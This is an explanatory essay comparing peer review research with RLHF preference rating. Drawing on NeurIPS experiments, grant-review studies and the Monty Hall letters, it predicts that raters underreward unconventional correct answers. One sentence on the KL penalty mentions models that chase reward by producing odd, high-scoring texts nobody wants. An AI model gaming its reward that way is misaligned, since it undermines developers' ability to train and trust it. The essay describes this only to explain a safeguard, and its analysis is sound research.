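# What peer review research predicts about human feedback on unconventional correct answers

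## What do preference raters and peer reviewers do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's opinions of the models' answers. A developer pays or asks people, called preference raters, to say which of two answers is better, then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind raters choose. In peer review, a much older practice, scientists judge the work of other scientists, and editors and funders use those judgements to decide what to publish and what to pay for.

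Preference raters and peer reviewers often judge work that they cannot fully check. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and raters rarely redo calculations. Researchers have studied peer review for decades, partly through experiments, and they know a fair amount about what reviewers miss and how they treat unorthodox work. They know less about raters. The evidence on reviewers may help predict which correct answers raters will score too low. Such predictions are inferences that can fail, and their reliability depends on how alike the two jobs are.

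### From a choice to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer teaches a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preference data, the recorded judgements of many raters, and fits a reward model to it. This second model takes a question and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. Third, the first model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. No rater needs to look at these answers, so a mistake that raters made in the second step can spread to questions they never saw.

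The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. An earlier experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asked people only to pick the best of four answers. It showed them four because a person who has already read the prompt can compare several answers with little extra effort.

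Much of what a rater thinks never reaches the model. Raters often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce this to a label showing which answer was chosen and which was rejected, so a rater who was torn leaves the same record as one who was certain. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

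To turn labels into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same question. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The log-odds of preferring A equal r(A) − r(B). A wins half the time when the rewards are equal, about 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training the reward model means choosing parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, this is done by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

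The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If four in five raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one, the best-fitting gap is ln 4, about 1.4, in favour of the wrong answer. More raters of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

The last step has a brake. A model that chases reward without limit tends to find odd texts that score well and that nobody wants, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

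average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how much the movement costs. The ideal solution of this problem has a simple form. For any two answers to a question, the odds of producing A instead of B after training equal the odds before training multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

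As an invented example, suppose the starting model gives the right but unexpected answer once for every nine times it gives the popular wrong one, and raters prefer the wrong one four to one. With β = 1, the odds of the right answer go from 1:9 to 1:36. With β = 0.5, they go to 1:144. If the raters had checked and preferred the right answer four to one, the odds at β = 1 would have risen to 4:9. The wrong answer would still be ahead because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior. An answer the starting model seldom gives therefore starts at a disadvantage, and low ratings multiply it. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, but the raters' mistakes carry over because the comparisons are the same.

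### Where human preference still counts in 2026

For mathematics and code, developers have largely replaced human raters with automatic checking, in which an answer earns its reward when a program confirms it, for instance by running tests or comparing the result with a known solution. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules and checking programs as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the trained model fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. The handbook also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

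That leaves advice, explanation, summaries, argument, tone and most writing. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Even for these tasks, human raters compete with AI judges. Developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents this as the way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended tasks that needs no human preference labels. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

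Developers still use human raters, though. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk given in November 2026, still lists human feedback as one of three main methods for training a model after its first pass over web text, along with imitation of examples and automatic checking. According to the textbook, leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, while academic work finds that AI-made preferences perform about as well. The exact mix of human and AI preferences at the largest companies is not public. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" as quality raters.

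Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is variation between judges that cancels out when a developer averages many of them, and bias is error in the same direction by most judges, which averaging doesn't remove. The rule may not hold for unconventional answers, because people who share an intuition also share its errors. If it did hold, averaging enough labels would remove the mistakes, and raters would pose no special threat to these answers.

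### Journal, conference and grant review

Evidence about reviewers comes from journals, large conferences and grant review. At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The authors can usually respond and revise before the editor decides. Large conferences, especially in computer science, have a fixed deadline. Each reviewer scores and comments on a batch of papers using a form, and the organisers choose from all the submissions at once. Grant reviewers assess requests for funding for work that has not yet been done, and panels often discuss the proposals and score them against the funder's criteria.

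Grant review is the main form of ex ante review, which judges a proposal before its results exist. Journals and conferences mostly practise ex post review, which judges finished work together with its results, though a few journals also accept studies ex ante, on the strength of the plan alone. A grant reviewer who marks down a strange proposal may have good reason to expect it to fail. A preference rater judges a finished answer that is already right or wrong, so evidence from ex post review is the closer match for AI feedback. The match is weaker when the rater cannot check the answer and can only guess whether it is right, much as a grant reviewer guesses whether a proposal will succeed.

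Peer review is also not a gold standard for judging raters. In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) write that reviewers may lack expertise in a paper's exact subject, that those who have it often lack the time and incentive to be thorough, and that reviewers often miss major errors and disagree with one another.

### Three ways for a correct answer to be unconventional

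An unconventional correct answer is right, but its conclusion, method or form departs from what most raters expect. Each kind of departure gives a rater a different reason to mark the answer down.

A departure in conclusion is an answer that contradicts what most people believe. For example, 0.999… with endless nines is exactly equal to 1, but many people who are told this feel sure that it must be a little less.

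An answer that departs in method reaches the expected result by an unexpected route. For example, most people work out how many matches a 64-player knockout tournament needs by adding up the rounds: 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. A shorter solution is to notice that each match eliminates one player and 63 players have to go. A rater who is looking for the sum may mistake this for a lucky guess or a skipped step.

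An answer that is unconventional only in form has the expected result and reasoning but an unusual presentation. For example, "No, 7 × 13" fully answers whether 91 is prime, but it can look careless next to three tidy paragraphs on divisibility.

A rater underrewards such an answer when they score it lower than they would after a full check. By this definition, a rater who fully understands the terse reply about 91 but prefers the longer one because it teaches more has not made a mistake.

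### The Monty Hall problem

The most famous example of an unconventional conclusion appeared in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's puzzle. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One door has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant didn't choose, shows a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch.

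She was right, provided the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch. The first choice is correct one time in three, and the host's move doesn't change that, since he can show a goat wherever the car is. The other two times, the car must be behind the other closed door, so switching wins two times in three.

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), a front-page *New York Times* article, reported vos Savant's estimate that she had received 10,000 letters, the great majority disagreeing with her answer. People with PhDs signed nearly 1,000 of the critical letters, many on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, wrote in one that once a door is shown to be a loser, each of the two remaining doors has a one-half chance of winning. He later conceded the mistake and called it "an intense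 professional embarrassment". Weiner's *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* quotes a follow-up column in which vos Savant reported that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer.

These figures do not measure how raters would behave. People who think a columnist is wrong are more likely to write to her than people who agree, so the percentages almost certainly overstate how common the error was. The puzzle as printed also never stated that the host had to open a door and offer the switch. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner explained to Tierney that, without this rule, a malicious host could ensure that switching always loses. Vos Savant accepted the point but replied that her critics, who had insisted the chance was one half, had not raised it.

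The letters show that many people with technical training, given a correct answer and enough time to write to a magazine, can reject it for the same wrong reason. If a panel of raters split 92 to 8, as the public's letters did, the Bradley-Terry model would give the wrong answer an advantage of ln(92/8), about 2.4. With the 65 to 35 split in the letters from universities, the wrong answer would still have an advantage of about 0.6. A developer today would not need to ask a panel, because a program can play the game ten thousand times and count how often switching wins the car. The puzzle is also now so well known that "switch" is the conventional answer. It is useful as a stand-in for questions where the popular intuition is still wrong and there is no program to check the answer.

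### How rating differs from reviewing

The most obvious difference is that a reviewer typically spends hours on a paper, while a rater spends minutes on a comparison. Answers are shorter than papers, so the gap is smaller than it sounds, but a surprising claim isn't easier to check just because it is short. Vos Savant's answer fits into one sentence, and some of her critics kept disagreeing through several more columns. Because raters have less time, they should underreward correct answers more often than the evidence on reviewers suggests, mainly answers with unusual conclusions or methods.

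Reviewers are peers of the people they judge, while raters are usually paid workers who know neither the subject nor the person who asked. Raters should therefore make more errors from ignorance than peer reviewers do, and fewer from self-interest. They should miss more correct answers that only a specialist would recognise, but they have no rival theory to protect. Aczel and colleagues mention reviewers who obstruct papers unfavourable to their own research, and a contractor comparing two chatbot replies has nothing similar at stake. Raters also don't normally see a famous name or university above an answer, so findings about prestige in peer review have little bearing on preference data.

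Peer reviewers give scores and written reasons, which an editor can weigh and an author can often answer. A rater's pairwise choice comes with no reasons and no chance to reply, so nobody learns when a rater rejects a decisive argument because it seemed too short. This should make underrewarding more frequent and harder to spot. Comparing two answers may also reduce underrewarding in some cases. If the answers contradict each other, the rater can see that at least one is wrong, and may check them when they wouldn't have checked a single confident answer. If both answers are equally odd, their oddness doesn't affect the choice, but this will be rare because both usually come from the same model and most of its answers are ordinary.

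Many journals, conferences and funders ask reviewers to judge originality, but preference raters are seldom asked to do so, as far as public documents show. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors give each InstructGPT answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and complete eleven yes-or-no items, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up information, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. None of the items covered novelty. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. These instructions date from 2022, and companies rarely publish their current ones. Still, if reviewers turn out to mark down unusual work even when their forms give credit for originality, raters whose forms give no such credit should mark it down at least as much.

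The remaining difference favours the raters. Many questions have a correct answer that somebody can look up or work out, whereas Aczel and colleagues note that research fields have no agreed standard even for a good review, let alone a good paper. Being able to check answers should reduce underrewarding, and it also lets researchers test the prediction by comparing raters' choices with known answers. But the advantage is limited. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Since 2022, automatic checking has taken over much of the work where truth was easiest to establish, so a larger share of the questions left to human raters puts them in much the same position as peer reviewers.

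## How much do reviewers agree, and what does disagreement do to training?

Peer review offers a partial test of Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias, because the organisers of one large conference have twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. These experiments measured how often reviewers disagree but not whether they share a mistake, which matters more for an unconventional answer.

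### Reviewing the same papers twice

In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,122 papers, and the organisers picked 10% of them at random for an experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. For each chosen paper, the organisers recruited two area chairs (the researchers who recommend a decision) and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random into two committees. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did and replied to each set of reviews separately.

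When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and neither accepted 580 (including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews). The committees disagreed on the other 203, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so if each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. Their actual disagreement rate was only about a third lower.

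The result looks worse for the accepted papers, because each committee rejected, on average, 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been 77.3%.

Many of these papers were borderline. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for their view. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they said the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so agreement among a few judges may be due to chance. The experiment was also flawed because, for 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had scored them higher, which may have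 caused some of the disagreement.

The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) and that their average scores for each paper correlated at 0.55. Each committee accepted about half of the other's choices, though with so few papers the true figure could be from about 38% to 64%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no sign that reviewing became less consistent.

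### Two reviewers, one manuscript

Single reviewers should agree less than committees do, because a committee pools several opinions. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. This means that about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts, and the rest came from reviewers scoring the same manuscript differently. Aczel and colleagues cite the figure as the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript.

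Even 0.34 may overstate agreement, because larger studies found less of it. When Bornmann and colleagues used a method that gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. Some of the studies instead reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average kappa was 0.17.

The worst result comes from grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. But the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, and *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains why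 that could lower measured agreement. An intraclass correlation compares the variation between proposals with the total variation, so it falls towards zero when the proposals are about equally good, even if the reviewers are sensible. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated the correlation at 0.34. When they restricted that sample to less than its top 69%, the estimate was exactly zero.

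So Pier and colleagues' result means that reviewers can hardly rank good proposals against one another, not that grant review is a lottery. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and also found low agreement, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29.

Discussion raises agreement among reviewers within a panel, but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on an earlier analysis of the mock NIH panels, reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. Between panels that had discussed the same applications, it was −0.05.

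### How much preference raters agree

Agreement among preference raters depends heavily on what they judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a 2026 paper on generating arguments, people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two raters agreed 56.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and alpha was 0.12. Agreement was higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a 2026 paper on AI caregivers, in which three raters compared each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations and reached a kappa of 0.52.

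Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of cases when they had first called one answer "much better", and in 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters is noise in each person's own judgments.

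At the other extreme, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons collected by NVIDIA, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept only the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart.

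This kind of filter removes careless ratings, but it can also remove ratings from people who checked the answers. Suppose the second answer is odd but correct, and five raters give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The average of all five is 0, a tie. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, so the dataset records that the conventional answer is better.

These figures are too different in kind to show whether raters agree more or less than reviewers. Single judgements are often unreliable in both groups, and 0.34 is a reasonable value for a worked example about either group.

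### More judges remove noise but not bias

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part peculiar to one judge, and that the peculiar parts are independent. Let r be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from the common part. Averaging n judges leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by n. The share of variation in the average that comes from the common part, called its reliability, is then

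R = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.61 for three judges and 0.84 for ten. At the lower values of r that Hesselberg and colleagues found, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

But the common part can include biases that reviewers share as well as the quality of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a similar model to about 6,000 NeurIPS scores and found that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation was common to reviewers and half was individual opinion. They call the common half objective quality, but the model can only establish that reviewers share it. If every reviewer takes off a point for an unfamiliar method, that deduction is in the common half too, and it usually makes the scores look more reliable. Cortes and Lawrence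 themselves point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

The same thing happens with votes. Suppose a pair contains a correct unusual answer and a wrong conventional one, and each rater independently picks the correct one with probability 0.4. A majority of three picks it with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

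If each rater is right with probability 0.4, the probability that the majority is right falls to about 0.25 with eleven raters. It rises to about 0.75 if each rater is right with probability 0.6. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect of majority voting in 1785.

| Number of judges | Reliability of their average (r = 0.34) | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
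|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 0.85 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 0.98 | 98% | 2% |

A developer can't tell from agreement rates which of the last two columns applies. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two raters who are each right 40% of the time. Raters can also agree often when most of them are wrong. Of the members of the public who wrote to Marilyn vos Savant about the Monty Hall problem, 92% rejected the correct answer, so two picked at random would agree about 85% of the time.

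To predict whether unusual correct answers will be underrewarded, a developer has to know whether raters tend to score them too low or too high, not just how much raters disagree. Finding out requires questions with known answers or evidence about what biases raters in the same direction.

Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. In a hypothetical dataset, 95% of the pairs are ordinary, and raters judge them correctly 80% of the time. The other 5% contain a correct unusual answer, which raters pick 40% of the time. Going from one rater per pair to a majority vote of eleven raters raises overall accuracy from 78% to 95%, but lowers accuracy on the unusual pairs from 40% to 25%.

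### What noise and bias do to a reward model

Random noise in the labels shrinks the gap between the rewards a model gives to right and wrong answers. Suppose careful raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time. Fitted to many such pairs, a Bradley-Terry model scores the right answer higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If coin tosses replace half of the labels, the right answer is preferred only 70% of the time and the gap falls to ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The right answer still scores higher, and the developer can compensate for the smaller gap by collecting more data or by lowering β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

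When bias leads raters to choose the correct unusual answer only 40% of the time, training on every vote gives the wrong answer a log-odds lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer instead trains only on the majority choice of eleven raters, the wrong answer wins 75% of the labels and its lead grows to about 1.12. At β = 1, training on every vote multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 0.67, while training on the majorities multiplies them by 0.33. Keeping the split votes therefore does less damage, but training still favors the wrong answer.

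Averaging out noise in ratings also takes many labels on similar answers. Most pairs get only a few ratings, so a reward model has to average across pairs that resemble each other. An unusual answer resembles few others, so its score may depend largely on what a handful of raters happened to think. This is an inference from how reward models learn, but it suggests that even with unbiased raters, a reward model could score some unusual answers too low and others too high.

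Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make errors, inconsistent errors may be better, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. Rejected authors can also submit elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found at least 427 published in other venues. By contrast, once training has turned the raters' opinions into one reward model, an answer that scores badly will get the same score every time the AI produces it.

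### Why picking only the best is more arbitrary

Area chairs at NeurIPS 2021 noted which papers could move up or down a category. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers selected | Share of one committee's choices that the other did not select | Same share if both drew lots |
|---|---|---|
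| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row covers papers that the committees chose for a talk or a spotlight. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Of these 54 choices, the other committee rejected 26 and accepted 22 as ordinary posters.

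This is partly because two short lists rarely overlap. But the advantage over random selection also shrank, from 35% for the actual decisions to 8% for talks and spotlights. Committees also chose these papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste than soundness is.

Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application scored well enough for funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the best. Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 NeurIPS papers' review scores with their later citations. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with slightly more citations (a correlation of 0.22), but there was no significant relationship among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying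 poor papers but not good ones, although citations are a rough measure of quality.

The likely reason is that good papers differ less from one another, while reviewers' opinions of them vary as much as they do for other papers. Erosheva and colleagues gave the same explanation for the funded NIH applications. If the variance between papers falls to a quarter of its original value and the rest of the variance stays the same, an intraclass correlation of 0.34 drops to 0.11.

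Preference raters often face this situation, because the two answers they compare usually come from the same model and may be about equally good. Something similar happens when a developer generates many answers and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Luck then decides much of the outcome. If the developer averages enough ratings to remove the luck, even a slight shared dislike of odd answers could decide the choice, because the answers differ little in quality. Underrewarding should therefore be easiest to miss among good answers, where a developer would see no obvious error.

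### When a split panel hurts a paper

Disagreement can affect a decision even when the average score is the same. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied 23,444 submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, excluding 2020. For each paper, they recorded the spread of reviewers' scores and whether the conference accepted it.

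Among papers with an average score above 6 out of 10, those whose scores varied more were less likely to be accepted (a correlation of −0.141). The same was true of borderline papers, with averages from 5 to 6 (−0.105). Below 5, papers whose scores varied more were slightly more likely to be accepted (0.086). Jung and colleagues suggest that one very negative review can get a paper rejected despite otherwise high scores, while one or two enthusiastic reviewers can get a paper accepted even when the others dislike it.

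All three effects are small, and the study was observational. The score bands are also wide. The scores of a paper averaging 9 have little room to vary, and the paper is almost certain to be accepted, so some of the effect in the top band may come from the average rather than the spread.

If unconventional work does split reviewers, these results suggest that the split would hurt it most when its average score is good. When the average is weak, a supportive reviewer can still help get the paper accepted, but only because an area chair reads the reviews and can side with the minority. Raters who dissent in preference data rarely have that chance. Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each choice in a sentence or two, but filtered the data using only the scores. A developer could instead re-examine answers that split raters widely, or even reward the split, as some proposals for grant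 review do.

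## Do reviewers mark down new or unorthodox work?

Collecting more ratings doesn't help an unusual correct answer if most judges dislike unusual work. Many scientists believe that peer reviewers do, and they can point to famous cases. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, mention that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, for being "too removed from reality". They also point out that such case studies tend to focus on peer review's failures. People retell Fermi's story because he was right, and few people write about strange papers that were accepted easily.

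To test whether reviewers penalize unusual work, researchers have to compare it with conventional work of similar quality. Some have written several versions of a fake paper and randomly assigned reviewers to them. Others have used keywords or references to estimate how unusual real submissions were. The fake-paper studies give cleaner comparisons, but there are few of them, and they test reactions to unwelcome results and treatments more than to new ideas.

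### Different versions of the same paper

For *A randomised controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy* (2000), Resch, Ernst and Garrow invented a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant and wrote it up twice. The two reports differed only in the treatment, which was hydroxycitrate (representing the orthodox drug) in one and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Garrow edited a nutrition journal and sent the reports out on its headed paper, so the reviewers thought they were judging a real submission. The journalist Geoff Watts described the study in *Times Higher Education*.

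The researchers divided 398 reviewers at random between the two versions and got 141 usable forms back. The orthodox version had about three times the odds of a favourable rating for importance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The reviewers also scored eight aspects of the report, including its methodology and reliability, and Watts notes that none of these scores differed significantly between the versions. Garrow was surprised that the gap in the overall ratings was so small, and thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance.

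Reviewers may also have had a good reason to hesitate. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Green objected that Ernst had not considered whether there was a rational basis for using the unconventional treatment. Homeopaths often dilute a substance until almost none of it is left, so a reviewer who knows this will suspect that a positive result is a fluke. But the form asked about importance, on a scale whose lowest point was "trivial even if true". If homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite, that would be more important than one more drug doing so. Reviewers who gave it a low score for importance were probably expressing disbelief rather than judging how important the result would be if true.

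Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether reviewers judge a manuscript differently when its results contradict their own views. He asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to assess a manuscript on how rewards affect motivation. Every version described the same procedure, but some reported results that fitted the behaviourist views common among these reviewers, and others reported the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods about 4.2 on average when the results agreed with their views and about 2.4 when they didn't, a large gap for identical methods. But Mahoney split the reviewers between several versions, so each group was small, and all the reviewers came from the same side of a single dispute almost fifty years ago.

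Reviewers' dislike of the conclusion lowered their scores for methods in Mahoney's experiment, but lowered only their general verdict in the appetite study. So a form with separate scores may not show that dislike.

### Grant proposals that are a little new and very new

Neither of these experiments varied how new the idea was. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tried to measure novelty in a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system. The school received 150 proposals, about six pages long on average. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 researchers from the school and gave each 15 proposals at random, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely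 impact on patients, care or research.

A librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, which held about 21 million articles at the time. They then ranked the proposals from least to most novel.

Evaluators seem to have liked some novelty but disliked too much of it. Scores first rose with novelty and then fell, and the fall came mainly from the most novel fifth of the proposals. A straight line fitted to the same data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one, which is about one standard deviation of all scores (roughly 2.6).

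This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could randomise who judged a proposal but not how novel it was. They had to adjust for other differences, such as the topic, the number of references and the applicant's publications. They had the information to do this for only 689 of the pairs, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that a missing control is unlikely to explain the penalty, because adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. However, the estimate grew tenfold with adjustments based on only about 50 proposals, so it depends heavily on whether those adjustments were the right ones. The researchers also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising on average.

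### Specialists give lower scores

The same experiment gives much firmer evidence about intellectual distance, or how far a piece of work is from the evaluator's own field. Boudreau and colleagues measured this distance by how little the keywords of each proposal overlapped with those of the evaluator's own papers. They assigned many evaluators to each proposal at random, so they could compare the scores that near and distant evaluators gave to the same proposal.

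Evaluators who had never published on these diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points higher after correcting for how harsh or lenient each evaluator was. The 0.86-point gap is about half the standard deviation that remains after removing differences between proposals and between evaluators, which is 1.7 points. Scores rose steadily with distance, and most evaluators showed the same pattern.

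Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score proposals in their own field lower because they notice more in them, and most of the extra things they notice are faults. For example, anyone can see why a cure would be useful, but it takes a specialist to see that the planned measurement won't work. If specialists were instead protecting their territory, they should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close to their field and very novel, because these are the most threatening. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this, and senior evaluators didn't behave differently from junior ones. If outsiders were simply guessing more, their scores should have been more scattered than those of specialists, but they weren't.

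Preference raters usually aren't specialists in the subject of the answers they judge, so if they behave like these evaluators, they should score generously. This wouldn't help an unusual answer much, because a rater who is equally generous to both answers in a pair still has to choose one, and is as likely to be generous to a wrong answer as to a right one. Even if specialists give lower scores, that doesn't show whether they would choose better.

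### Risk and novelty in NIH grants

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined a far larger sample of 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. They checked whether each grant was renewed, and about 45% were. There is no agreed measure of risk in science, so they used four and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each.

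| What made a grant count as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Its papers included both great successes and failures | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Its papers challenged earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| The researcher moved away from their own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| The topic stood out from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points lower |

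But more novel grants were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely to be. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty much as Boudreau and colleagues did, by counting pairs of keywords that had first appeared together within the previous three years. Adding novelty to the analysis hardly changed the penalty for risk, so novelty and risk seem to be separate, and a grant can have one without the other.

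This may not contradict Boudreau and colleagues' finding that the most novel proposals scored lower. Every grant in the sample had already won funding once, so reviewers had probably already rejected the proposals that looked too strange. Reviewers of a renewal can also look at what the researcher achieved with the first grant, and a novel idea that has already produced good papers is easier to support than an untested one.

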